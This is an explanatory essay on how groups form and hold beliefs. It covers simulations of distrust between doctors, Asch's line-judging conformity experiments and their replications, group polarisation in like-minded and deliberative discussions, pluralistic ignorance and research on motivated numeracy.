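Without distrust, every simulated community reached agreement, usually on the better treatment. With distrust, 40% of runs across all settings ended in agreement on the better treatment, 10% in agreement on the worse one and 50% in polarisation. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these figures too seriously, since they depend on the choice of settings. They also counted a run as polarised even if only one agent held out.

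When m, the level of distrust, was 1 or less, agents never completely ignored each other and eventually agreed, but at m = 1 they took two or three times as long as agents without distrust. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) also found that agents in variations on this model took longer to reach the truth when they discounted other people's evidence. When m was above 1, greater distrust made polarisation more common and left more agents with the false belief. Results were generally worse still when agents treated a distrusted colleague's report as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

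In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), Weatherall and O'Connor extended the model to several unrelated questions. Agents placed more trust in those who agreed with them more closely across all the questions. The community tended to split into factions, so an agent's belief on one question helped predict their belief on another. This might partly explain why Americans' opinions on climate science and gun ownership are correlated, although a common ideology or political alliances could also produce that pattern.

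These simulations don't show that people should trust everyone equally, because their agents all report honest data. By contrast, a research committee set up by the American tobacco industry in 1954 selectively shared misleading results. O'Connor and Weatherall cite a model with such a biased source, in which communities did better if members could learn to discount it. They suggest distrusting sources whose data persistently differ from most other people's, rather than sources whose conclusions differ from one's own. For Lyme disease, they propose that independent researchers review the evidence, since each side might trust people whose beliefs are closer to its own than the other side's are. A later section covers philosophical defences of distrust.

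### Is it worse to agree on an error or to stay divided?

In *Learning Whom to Trust*, Bontemps and Banerjee (2026) simulated two communities with 400 members in total, who repeatedly chose between two options and gave more weight to people who seemed confident. Regret, the total reward a group misses by not always choosing the better option, averaged 11,988 when both communities agreed on the worse option and 5,998 when the communities settled on different options.

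Wrong agreement led to about twice the loss of division only because twice as many people were wrong. Each wrong choice lost 0.1 on average, so 400 people choosing wrongly for 300 rounds would lose 12,000, and half as many people would lose 6,000. If nine tenths of a divided population had been on the wrong side, the loss would have been 10,800. These figures leave out the harms of division itself, such as quarrels or an inability to act together. But a divided population still includes people who use the better option, and others could learn from them if trust recovered.

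Under one set of conditions, moderate influence between people reduced regret from about 7,400, when everyone learned alone, to 450. Under another, strong influence raised it from about 4,800 to about 12,000, because confident early mistakes spread before people had gathered enough evidence to correct them. When influence was strong, frequent contact between the communities tended to spread one community's mistake to the other, while very little contact tended to keep them divided.

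### From simulated groups to real ones

These models show that a community can abandon a better treatment even when everyone reports honestly and reasons well, and that it can split permanently without the stupidity, corruption or fear of colleagues that people usually blame. Weatherall and O'Connor call this "how possibly" modelling. The models give us a reason not to infer bad faith just because the Lyme dispute has lasted for decades, but they don't establish that distrust has kept it going.

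The models also do not show how often any of this happens. Nobody has measured m for a real profession, and Bontemps and Banerjee say that their model does not describe any particular population. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore put more trust in results that hold when the assumptions change. The need for transient diversity held in all the models they discuss, but the benefit of limiting contact often disappeared.

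Nearly all these models share some assumptions, so comparing the models can't test those assumptions. Smaldino and colleagues point out that the agents share a goal and can agree on which solution is better. In practice, colleagues compete for jobs, and doctors may disagree about what counts as recovery.

The agents in O'Connor and Weatherall's model also have no group identity. Jill distrusts Ian only because of what he believes about the treatment, whereas a real doctor may distrust a study as soon as she sees which clinic it came from. Researchers could test this by giving doctors on both sides of the Lyme dispute the same trial report under different authors' names and measuring how much each version changed their minds.

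## How far do people follow their own group against what they see?

Doctors on either side of the Lyme dispute have to interpret ambiguous evidence, so their colleagues unsurprisingly influence them. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the early 1950s, by contrast, participants could plainly see the right answer. Deutsch and Gerard borrowed their line-matching task from these experiments.

### The line experiments

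Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, put male college students in groups of seven to nine and showed them a card with one line and a card with three. The students took turns saying aloud which of the three lines matched the single line in length. All but one student in each group were confederates whom Asch had told what to answer. They left the real participant the second-to-last seat so that he would hear nearly all of their answers before giving his own.

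The confederates answered correctly in six of the 18 rounds, including the first two, to seem trustworthy. In each of the other 12, they all chose the same wrong line, which was between ¾ inch and 1¾ inches too long or too short. They did not argue with the participant or act surprised when he disagreed.

The 123 participants gave wrong answers in 36.8% of those 12 rounds. Thirty-seven control students, who wrote their answers down without knowing anyone else's, were wrong 0.7% of the time. Twenty-nine participants (24%) never followed the group, six followed it every time, and the median was three errors. At one of the three colleges, the confederates were often the participant's acquaintances and sometimes his friends, but error rates did not differ significantly between the colleges.

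Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, also varied the number of confederates. Participants made errors 3.6% of the time against one confederate, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Larger majorities made little further difference, and the error rate against 15 was 31.2%.

Giving way may have been rational. Suppose everyone judges such lines correctly 99% of the time and, for simplicity, that only lines A and B are in question. For a participant who thinks A matches, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of A. If one other person honestly says B, the odds become even, and if a second does too, they become 99 to 1 in favour of B. By this calculation, participants facing two opponents should nearly always have given way, but they rarely did.

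The calculation assumes that the others are sincere and judge independently. Many of the participants who gave way suspected that the others were following the first person to speak, in which case all the answers together would be no stronger evidence than the first. They went along anyway, which suggests that they were not simply treating the answers as evidence. In interviews, some said they hadn't wanted to spoil the experimenter's results. Others thought that disagreeing revealed some defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. Some quickly concluded that they were wrong and the group was right.

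Some participants came to believe that the majority was right, but kept giving their own answers because they felt obliged to report what they saw.

### One other dissenter

When Asch gave the participant a partner who answered correctly, errors fell to a quarter of their usual rate. The textbook chapter *Conformity* (Adetula, Adetula and colleagues) puts the rate with a partner at 5%. Participants felt warmly towards the partner but denied that he was the reason they answered independently.

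The partner might have helped because he was right or only because he disagreed with the others. To find out, Asch used dissenters who were also wrong. When the dissenter's answer was closer to the truth than the majority's, the majority's effect fell by about a third. When the dissenter's answer was even further from the truth than the majority's, participants made errors only 9% of the time. This second dissenter couldn't help participants find the right line, but he showed them that they could disagree without anything terrible happening, and perhaps also that people in the room made mistakes.

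The protection did not last if the partner changed sides. In one version, he answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. During those six rounds, 18 of 27 participants made no errors. Once he switched, participants immediately began to follow the majority about as often as those who had never had a partner. When he instead left the room for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less.

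### Seventy years of repetitions

Bond and Smith's *Culture and Conformity* (1996) combined 133 experiments that used Asch's kind of task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. Error rates averaged 29% and ranged from 0% to 60%. Experiments that followed Asch's procedure strictly averaged 25%, compared with 36.8% in his own. Conformity was higher in countries where people valued the group more relative to the individual, and in the United States it had declined since the 1950s.

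The effect has declined but not disappeared. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) recruited 210 people at the University of Bern and placed each with five confederates, who gave wrong answers in six of ten rounds. Participants who were not paid for correct answers went along with the confederates' wrong answers 33% of the time, compared with 25% for those who received one Swiss franc per correct answer. Even this small payment removed about a quarter of the errors, so some participants probably went along because a wrong answer lost them no money.

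Paying people for correct answers may increase conformity when the right answer is hard to see. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment by Baron and colleagues in which participants had to identify people they had seen. A chance to win $20 halved conformity when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. People who badly want to be right may rely on their own eyes when they can and on other people when they can't. But the experiment had only 90 participants, and other studies of payment have had conflicting results.

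Franzen and Mader also asked five political questions, such as whether Swiss trade unions should have more power. On that question, 72% of participants said yes when the confederates said yes, and 29% said yes when the confederates said no. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions. Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38% and compare it with the 33% for lines, but the two figures measure different things. The political figure compares people pushed in opposite directions, so if both majorities were equally persuasive, each changed the answers of about 19% of participants. Many of the students may also have had no firm opinion on these questions.

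### When the majority is one's own group

Asch's participants and confederates were all male students. According to Spears, Turner thought this shared identity was essential to the effect. When people judge lines, the relevant group may be as broad as everyone with normal eyesight, and disagreement within it is puzzling enough to make them doubt their own perception. Disagreement from people in a different kind of group is easier to dismiss.

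Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990), in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, tested how far people follow their own group by varying whether the confederates belonged to the participant's group and whether participants answered publicly or privately. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, a paper on language models, report that participants in that study conformed 58% of the time with an in-group majority and 8% with an out-group majority. These widely repeated figures describe public answers. Soffer and colleagues also give a neutral baseline of 32%, but they cite the same rate for one of Asch's experiments, so the baseline may not come from a comparison group in the 1990 study.

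When participants answered in private, their own group influenced them less than in public, and the out-group influenced them more. Some had presumably agreed with their own group in public without being convinced. The out-group's greater influence is more surprising, and suggests that people took outsiders' answers as evidence to some extent but didn't want to be heard agreeing with them. Participants also reported feeling more uncertain when the people who contradicted them were from their own group, which gives Turner's explanation some support.

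A difference of 50 percentage points is far larger than we would expect from other experiments. In Bond and Smith's analysis of American experiments, an out-group majority reduced conformity by about a fifth of a standard deviation, or very roughly 7 percentage points. In the full international set, the difference was not significant after Bond and Smith accounted for national culture and other features of the experiments. Few of the experiments used an out-group majority, though, and labelling strangers as out-group members may reduce conformity much less than a real rivalry does.

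Ušto and colleagues (2019) used a more serious division, ethnicity. They tested Bosniak students in Sarajevo with confederates who seemed to share their ethnic origin, seemed to have a different one, or gave no sign of it. Capuano and Chekroun (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, report that 59% of the students conformed at least once, and that they conformed more to an in-group majority than to an out-group one. The difference is in the same direction as in the 1990 result, but fewer than 100 students took part, too few to show much about its size.

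### What people say and what they believe

Bond argues in *Group Size and Conformity* that normative influence is probably stronger when people answer publicly and face to face, and informational influence when they answer privately. But he and Smith found no significant difference in conformity between experiments where the majority would learn the participant's answer and those where it would not. This is weak evidence that an audience doesn't matter, because only 14 of the 133 experiments kept the answer from the majority, and those 14 also differed from the rest in other ways.

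Experiments that directly vary privacy often show a difference between public and private conformity. Capuano and Chekroun describe one by Aramovich and colleagues (2012), in which 170 students discussed torture in an online chat. The students conformed more in public than in private, but the majority still influenced the opinions they gave afterwards. Those who considered the issue a matter of moral conviction resisted the majority more in both settings. In a mock jury study by Garcia and colleagues (2021), jurors who changed their vote had also partly changed their assessment of the evidence. People who agree in public may therefore be partly persuaded and partly pretending, and an observer who hears only their vote can't tell how much of each.

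Other members of the group have the same difficulty. Suppose 70 of a group's 100 members privately doubt its doctrine, but 60 of those 70 say they believe it. Everyone hears 90 people agree and 10 dissent. A member who assumes that people mean what they say will think doubters are rare, though they are the majority. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members privately reject a view or norm but wrongly think that most others accept it.

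A member who allowed for the pressure would learn almost nothing from hearing someone agree. All 30 believers profess the doctrine, but 86% of the doubters do too, which gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.17.

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. Each person who does this adds to the pressure on everyone else. Kuran also explained how this pattern can suddenly collapse. Suppose ten villagers want to give up a fast. One is willing to break it alone, another will do so once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. All ten will soon be eating. But if the first villager decides to wait until someone else has eaten, nobody begins, even though opinion in the village has hardly changed. Kuran used this idea to explain why the fall of Eastern Europe's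 communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the governments' opponents.

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) documented a case of pluralistic ignorance in Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives worked. In a sample of about 500 young married men in Riyadh, 87% privately agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters underestimated how many others in the room agreed. The researchers told a random half the true figure. About 32% of these men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. Months later, their wives were also more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home. Some men may have given the researchers the answer they thought was expected, but that would not explain why learning the true figure changed what they did.

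### Was it really conformity?

Asch's participants went against the majority in 63.2% of their answers, according to an article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. The article adds that the results could equally be taken to show people's confidence in their own perception. Many accounts of Asch's work instead stress that three quarters of participants gave way at least once, a figure that counts a man who went along once in 12 rounds the same as one who did so every time. Asch himself emphasised that most answers were independent, and objected to theories that reduced social influence to submission.

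Bert Hodges and Anne Geyer developed this reading in *A Nonconformist Account of the Asch Experiments* (2006). They argue that participants were trying to respect several values, including truth, trust in others and solidarity with them. Someone who usually reports what he sees but occasionally agrees with the others may be showing that he takes them seriously while still letting them know he disagrees. Bond and Smith similarly suggest that in cultures that value harmony, it may be more accurate to call going along "tactfulness" and standing apart tactlessness.

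This reading fits the participants who went along to avoid spoiling the results, and it fits the effect of a small payment. It fits less well with those who were trying to hide a defect they thought they had. Participants who gave way also underestimated how often they had done so, which would be odd if they had been deliberately limiting how often they agreed.

### Accuracy outside the laboratory

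In the 12 rounds that Asch counted, the majority was always wrong, so following it could only lead to errors. In the other six, the confederates were right, and participants made three errors in 738 answers (0.4%), while the control group made six in 222 on the same lines (2.7%). Hearing the right answer seems to have prevented some errors, though the control group made too few for a precise estimate.

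By these figures, a correct majority reduced errors by about 2.3 percentage points, and a wrong one increased them by about 36. On questions this easy, hearing the majority therefore improves accuracy only if the majority is right roughly 16 times for every time it is wrong. But on harder questions, someone who would be right only 60% of the time alone does better to follow any majority that is right more often than that.

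Participants also could not do most of what people normally do when they disagree, such as asking the others what they saw, measuring the lines, or discussing the matter. Outside the laboratory people often can, and groups are seldom unanimous unless dissenters have left or learned to keep quiet. On the other hand, Asch's participants risked only 20 minutes of embarrassment, usually among people they didn't know well, whereas a villager or an employee may have to live with the majority for years.

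Whether shared identity made people more or less accurate depended only on whether their own group was right. In the 1990 experiment, the two majorities gave equally bad answers, so participants who dismissed the outsiders did well. They would have dismissed the outsiders just as readily if the outsiders had answered a hard question correctly.

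## Does talk among like-minded people make their views more extreme?

Asch's participants heard one another's answers but could not discuss them. When people who broadly agree discuss a question, their average view often moves further in the direction it already leaned. Psychologists call this group polarisation.

Suppose five neighbours rate their support for a new road at 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 out of 10, for an average of 6.8. The group has polarised if they all move to 8, because the average has risen, but not if they all move to 6.8, because they only agree more than before. Group polarisation differs from the lasting split into two camps that O'Connor and Weatherall modelled, but it can widen such a split, for example if the road's supporters and opponents meet separately and each group polarises.

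### From risk to opinions in general

James Stoner came across the effect in 1961, while writing a master's thesis at MIT. He asked management students to advise imaginary people who had to choose between a safe option and a riskier but more rewarding one. An engineer, for example, could keep a secure job on a modest salary or join a new company that might fail. Working alone, each student first gave the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the risk. The students then discussed each case in groups and agreed on an answer. The groups usually accepted worse odds than their members had on average.

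Psychologists named this the "risky shift" and spent much of the 1960s trying to explain why groups favoured risk. But a few of the dilemmas, such as whether a couple with sharp disagreements should marry, tended to make groups more cautious. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the effect was not specific to risk. French secondary-school students who already thought well of President de Gaulle thought better of him after discussion, and their dislike of Americans deepened. According to an EBSCO summary, Moscovici and Zavalloni found polarisation likely when participants feel personally involved in the subject. Few people would feel that involved in judging the length of lines, as in Asch's experiments.

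### Arguments, comparison and repetition

One explanation is that like-minded people have a one-sided pool of arguments. Suppose three of the neighbours each know two arguments for the road and one against it. The arguments for it are all different, but all three know the same argument against it. Once they have shared their arguments, each knows six for the road and one against, and may well support it more strongly without feeling any pressure to do so.

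A second explanation is that people compare themselves with others. Someone who rates the road at 7 may think of herself as an unusually keen supporter, then learn that the average is 6.8 and move to 8 to be clearly above it. If several neighbours do this, the average rises even if nobody offers an argument.

The two explanations make different predictions about a group that is evenly split. If arguments matter most, the sides should move closer together, because each hears points it had not considered. If people mainly compare themselves with their own side, the sides should move apart. Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein created such groups in two experiments with 455 students, reported in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*. The sides moved much closer together, and ordinary group polarisation also occurred but was small by comparison. The sides converged less on popular topics, perhaps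 because participants had already heard most of the arguments.

In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Burnstein and Vinokur argued that social comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarisation. Their critics Sanders and Baron held that comparison motivates people to shift their views and that arguments make shifting easier. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis of 33 effects from 21 articles found that both processes contributed, but the effects of arguments tended to be larger.

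The first explanation requires members to tell each other something new, but in the hidden-profile experiments, groups mostly discussed what everyone already knew. Repeating familiar views can also make people more extreme. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each group member talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. People who expressed their views repeatedly became more extreme, especially in groups whose members used one another's arguments. This shift is hard to justify, because repeating a claim doesn't make it more likely to be true.

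### A norm set against another group

Turner's self-categorisation theory offers a third explanation. According to the theory, members conform to the position that best represents their group, which he called the prototype. The prototype isn't simply the average, because it also has to distinguish the group from others. Turner measured how well a position does both with the metacontrast ratio:

metacontrast ratio = average distance from out-group members ÷ average distance from other in-group members

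Suppose a group's members stand at 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a ten-point scale and compare themselves with outsiders at 1 and 2. The member at 6 is an average of 4.5 points from the outsiders (5 and 4) and 1.33 points from her fellow members (2, 1 and 1). Her ratio is 4.5/1.33, or about 3.38. The table gives each member's ratio and shows how it changes when the outsiders stand elsewhere.

| Member's position | Out-group at 1 and 2 | Out-group at 9 and 10 | Out-groups at both ends |
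|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 2.75 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.63 | **3.38** | **3** |
| 6 | **3.38** | 2.63 | **3** |
| 7 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 2 |

The members' average is 5.5 throughout. When the out-group is at 1 and 2, the prototype is 6, so a group that conforms to it moves up. The member at 7 is further from the out-group, but she is too far from the other members to be the prototype. When the out-group is at 9 and 10, the prototype is 5, and the same four people would move down to conform to it. With out-groups at both ends, 5 and 6 tie for prototype, so the group has no reason to move either way.

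Hogg, Turner and Davidson (1990), in *Polarized Norms and Social Frames of Reference*, derived predictions of this kind for decisions about risk. A group should become more cautious when it faces a risky out-group and bolder when it faces a cautious one, and a group with an out-group on each side should not polarise. Spears's description of British and Dutch people moving apart in conversations about British food fits this account. A one-sided pool of arguments can't easily explain why a group would change direction when its opponents change, unless thinking about different opponents brings different arguments to mind. If the theory is right, a group's conclusion about a tax or a vaccine may depend partly on which people its members want to differ from.

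### Like-minded citizens

The legal scholar Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, called the effect a "striking empirical regularity". Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested it on 63 people from two cities in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with others from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues, and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. Participants' views became more extreme even when they gave them anonymously, so they were not just trying to please the group.

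All the Colorado groups were like-minded, so the experiment can't show whether mixed groups would have behaved differently. *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers* (Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley, 2023) compared the two kinds of group, using 724 supporters of the Labour and Conservative parties in England. In late 2021, participants watched a five-minute video about the government's plan to tighten the asylum rules. Most then discussed it on Zoom for half an hour in groups of six to eight, with a facilitator who intervened as little as possible. The researchers randomly assigned people either to a group from their own party or to one with equal numbers from both.

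On a scale from 0 to 10, Conservatives' support for the plan initially averaged 7.8 and Labour supporters' averaged 2.2. Discussion in like-minded groups left this gap more than a point wider than discussion in mixed groups did. That is a large effect for half an hour of talk with strangers, on an issue where the parties were already far apart.

Hobolt and colleagues also measured affective polarisation, which is warmth towards one's own side combined with dislike of the other. They calculated it as the difference between participants' ratings of how they felt about each party, on a scale of up to 100. Relative to where they had started, like-minded groups ended up about 5 points more polarised than mixed groups. Discussion reduced polarisation in mixed groups by 3.2 points, which was more than the 1.97 points it added in like-minded groups.

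The affective result came mainly from Labour supporters. Hobolt and colleagues speculate that people whose party is out of power have more need to defend their side. The party ratings alone are weak evidence that the two groups differ, because the effect for Conservatives was only slightly smaller than for Labour supporters, though not statistically significant. But on more detailed questions about attachment to one's own side and hostility to the other, Conservatives showed no effect.

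### Discussion with rules and balanced information

Finnish political scientists ran a more structured experiment in 2012 and got a different result. They surveyed residents of the Turku region about immigration, left out those with moderate views, and brought 207 of the others together for a day of discussion. Participants heard a briefing on basic facts, and a trained moderator in each group read out rules about respecting other opinions and giving reasons for one's own.

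The survey scored attitudes from 0 (most hostile to immigration) to 14 (most favourable). In the five groups whose members were all hostile, the average score rose by 0.67 points by the end of the day. Three weeks later the total rise was 1.1 points, from 5.05 to 6.15. The average score of hostile participants in mixed groups rose more during the day, from 4.33 to 6.12. Only the ten groups whose members were all favourable polarised, becoming slightly more favourable.

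The hostile groups clearly did not become more hostile, but the evidence that discussion made them more tolerant is weaker than it looks. Scores also rose, by 0.49 points, among hostile people in a control group who only filled in questionnaires. Discussion therefore added only about 0.18 points by the end of the day, and the control group did not take part in the later survey. The hostile people who came also had less extreme views than those who accepted an invitation but stayed at home.

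In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Sunstein argued that groups of people with extreme tendencies are likely to shift most. In Turku, the most hostile members of the like-minded groups moved most, but towards tolerance. Some of that movement may be a statistical artefact, because people who give extreme answers on one survey tend to give less extreme ones on the next.

Deliberative Polls have a similar structure. Organisers invite a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issues in small moderated groups and question experts. Participants do not vote, and give their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire. An analysis of 21 such polls, covering 372 groups and 139 issues, found that participants changed their opinions by about a fifth of the scale on average, but not consistently towards an extreme. Groups moved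 towards the nearer end of the scale on only 45% of the issues they discussed, and the average shift was slightly towards the middle.

That is good evidence that discussion doesn't inevitably make people more extreme, but much weaker evidence about like-minded groups, because organisers assign participants to groups at random and most groups contain a range of opinion.

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe a Deliberative Poll that brought 526 American voters to Dallas for a long weekend in 2019. Of the 47 proposals they discussed, 26 sharply divided the parties. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and participants' hostility towards the other party also declined. In a control group of 844 people who did not attend, views on the proposals changed very little.

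But two parties can come closer together while one of them becomes more extreme. On four of the five divisive immigration proposals, Democrats moved further towards their own end of the scale, and the gap narrowed because Republicans moved even more in the same direction. On the refugee question, for example, Democratic opposition rose from 58% to 75%. The gap did not narrow on a Green New Deal, a plan for major investment in infrastructure and renewable energy. It was 4.59 points before the weekend and 4.98 after, though the change was not statistically significant.

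### When talk polarises and when it moderates

*Deliberation and polarization* (2023) reviews 80 studies of discussion, from short classroom exercises to citizens' assemblies that lasted several weekends. Discussion increased polarisation in 29 of them and reduced it in 31, and the rest had no clear result. The studies define polarisation in different ways, and some measure hostility instead of opinions. Even so, the results vary with who took part and whether someone guided the discussion:

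| Type of discussion | Number of studies | Polarisation increased | Polarisation decreased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded or otherwise similar members | 11 | 64% | 27% |
| Diverse members | 42 | 26% | 55% |
| With a facilitator | 46 | 24% | 52% |
| Without a facilitator | 25 | 56% | 16% |

We can't tell from these figures how much each feature matters by itself, because political scientists often combine diverse groups, facilitators and balanced information. Most of the political science studies found that discussion reduced polarisation, while most of the social psychology studies found that discussion increased it. Researchers in each field may also find it easier to publish the result their colleagues expect. A facilitator may help by drawing out neglected arguments, or may just make participants aware that the organisers hope for moderation.

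Still, the mechanisms give reasons to expect these features to work. Balanced briefings add arguments that a like-minded group lacks. Confidential questionnaires give people less reason to compete over who is most committed. Members spend less time repeating their own positions if a moderator asks for the pros and cons of a policy instead of each person's verdict. Working with the other side on a task, such as writing questions for the experts, may make it seem less important to differ from that side.

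Like-minded groups sometimes become more moderate without this much structure. In *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025) gave 216 people ten points each, worth 50 cents a point, to divide between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Participants first decided alone. They then discussed the decision in groups of three for up to 15 minutes by anonymous chat, voted, and decided alone again.

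In groups made up only of selfish participants, people kept an average of 9.04 points when they first decided alone, 7.19 when they voted as a group, and 8.58 when they decided alone again. In groups of generous participants, the average rose slightly, from 2.94 points to 3.42, but that change could easily be due to chance.

Participants may have been more generous in groups because it is embarrassing to argue for keeping everything. If people admire fairness, comparison with others should make even a selfish group more generous. Real money is a weaker explanation, because participants also had money at stake when they decided alone. The return to 8.58 suggests that they had gone along with a norm without being persuaded by it. They also had little room to polarise, since someone who already keeps nine points out of ten can keep only one more.

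The voting rule had a limited effect. Selfish groups voted to keep 6.8 points when they had to be unanimous and 7.6 when the median vote decided, but Jachimowicz and Puppe found no significant difference for other groups. Of the 37 groups that could decide by median vote, 29 voted unanimously anyway.

Juries can become more extreme even though they usually have to agree on a verdict. In his essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Sunstein describes research he did with Schkade and Daniel Kahneman on punitive damages, payments meant to punish a wrongdoer. Juries tended to award more than their median member had favoured beforehand, and sometimes as much as the highest figure any member had chosen. The researchers suspected that it is easier to argue for punishing a company more harshly than for punishing it more mildly. If so, juries become harsher for much the same reason that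 selfish groups become more generous, which is that one side is easier to defend aloud.

### When the more extreme view is the better one

A view is extreme only relative to a scale, and the truth can lie anywhere on that scale. Doctors in the 1950s who became increasingly convinced that smoking causes lung cancer were moving towards an extreme, and they were right. The textbook chapter *Group Influence* therefore explains both good and bad outcomes of group discussion as the result of members' initial inclinations growing stronger.

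Sometimes people should become more extreme after talking. Suppose a test of a well is right two thirds of the time, whether or not the water is safe, so that a favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 2. Three villagers start at even odds, test the well separately and each get a favourable result. Each now thinks there is a 67% chance that the well is safe. When they compare results, all three should raise that to 89%, because the combined odds are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1. If they had all heard about the same test, they should have stayed at 67%.

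A like-minded group can still go wrong when its evidence is honest and independent, because people with contrary evidence are missing. Suppose ten villagers test the well, and six get a favourable result and four an unfavourable one. Each favourable result doubles the odds, and each unfavourable one halves them. If only the six meet, they move from even odds to 64 to 1, or 98%, but all ten results together give odds of only 4 to 1, or 80%. The six interpreted their own results correctly but forgot that villagers with unfavourable results had no reason to come to their meeting.

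The benefit of pooling what members know can outweigh this problem. In Becker, Porter and Centola's experiment, people became more accurate after seeing answers only from their own party.

### Protected discussion among the disadvantaged

Political theorists call discussion among like-minded people enclave deliberation, and some defend it. Jane Mansbridge argued in the 1990s that a just society needs protected places where people with little power can talk and organise among themselves.

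Suppose six nurses have each seen a surgeon make the same mistake. In a meeting with the surgeons, each nurse may assume she misunderstood what she saw, or fear the consequences of mentioning it. If the nurses first meet alone, they learn that all six saw it. They leave that meeting better informed, and more critical of the surgeon than any of them was before. A rule that every discussion must include both sides could have kept them from learning that the others had seen the mistake too.

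Christopher Karpowitz and colleagues (2009) argued that organisers of public forums should make room for such enclaves. In the case they studied, disadvantaged participants learned about the issue and considered a variety of views without polarising. They also persuaded outsiders that their discussions had been legitimate. The case shows that enclaves can be open-minded, though a single case can't establish how often they are.

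Whether people need a separate meeting depends on how badly the mixed one would go. In the 21 Deliberative Polls, groups moved towards the initial opinions of their male, better-educated or richer members slightly less than half the time, so those members do not seem to have dominated. But the polls had trained moderators, which most workplaces and town meetings lack, and a group's final opinion doesn't show who was afraid to speak.

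Mansbridge also warned that people who talk only within their enclave may encourage one another not to listen to anyone else, and may never learn to explain themselves in words that outsiders understand. She therefore wanted them to move back and forth between the enclave and the wider public. The nurses still need to talk to the surgeons, who may know something about the operation that would explain what the nurses saw.

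## Do people reject evidence to keep their place in a group?

The surgeons might not believe six reports from nurses that a colleague is careless. Six may be too few to show it. Or the prospect of falling out with his colleagues if he accepted the reports may affect how a surgeon judges them, even though he is trying to be fair. The second case would be an example of identity-protective cognition.

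*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, 2013) compares two explanations for public disagreement about matters such as climate change. The more familiar one is that many people don't understand the science. The other is identity-protective cognition, in which people reason in ways that protect their place in a group. Kahan and colleagues expected this to be rare. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. But once a position on some fact becomes a sign of loyalty, an ordinary citizen risks more by disagreeing with her friends than by being wrong. People who reason well have the same incentive to side with their group and more skill at finding arguments, so Kahan and colleagues expected them to be the most divided.

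### Skin cream and gun control

To test this, they gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each participant then read about an imaginary experiment and judged what its results showed. Some read about a cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

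Many people compare 223 with 75, or 223 with 107, and conclude that the cream works. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* uses the same four numbers and explains that the right method is to compare proportions. About 75% of those who used the cream got better (223 out of 298), compared with 84% of those who didn't (107 out of 128), so the cream did harm. Kahan and colleagues chose numbers for which both shortcuts give the wrong answer. In another version, they swapped the column headings, which made the cream effective.

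The remaining participants saw the same numbers, but these now showed whether crime had fallen or risen in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, instead of whether rashes had got better or worse. The numbers supported the ban in one version and counted against it in the other.

Overall, 59% of participants got the problem wrong. Among those in the top tenth for numeracy, 75% solved the skin-cream problem, but only 57% solved the gun problem. Kahan and colleagues estimated that among highly numerate partisans (seven of nine numeracy questions right), those whose politics fit the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to solve the gun problem than their opponents. Among partisans with three questions right, the gap was 25 points. There was no meaningful partisan gap on the skin-cream problem.

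Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people accept the quick answer if they like it, and do the arithmetic only if they don't. This became known as motivated numeracy. The numerate participants did at least as well as the others in every version, and much better when the right answer was welcome. They were more divided because they mostly corrected the mistakes that went against their own side, not because they talked themselves into errors. An accountant who rechecks only the totals that look wrong does something similar, even if she has no stake in the result.

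The experiment also had two weaknesses. First, the difference between the two gaps was imprecise, at 20 points, give or take 16. If the participants were spread evenly, each combination of political side and gun-ban result included only about 14 top scorers, so the estimate depends heavily on a few answers. Second, participants were 26 points more likely to solve the gun problem when the data counted against the ban, which Kahan and colleagues had not predicted. They suggested that many people, whatever their politics, expected a ban to fail. But if expectations can have such a large effect, they may also explain part of the gap between the parties.

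### Later tests of motivated numeracy

By 2023, one independent team, in Australia, had reproduced the finding, six studies had failed to, and three had mixed results, according to the count in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). That paper classes *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) as mixed, whereas *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists it among the studies that did not find the effect.

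A guest post published by Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether one of the failed replications was convincing. Kahan also argued that small samples of easily recruited people might not include enough typical Americans.

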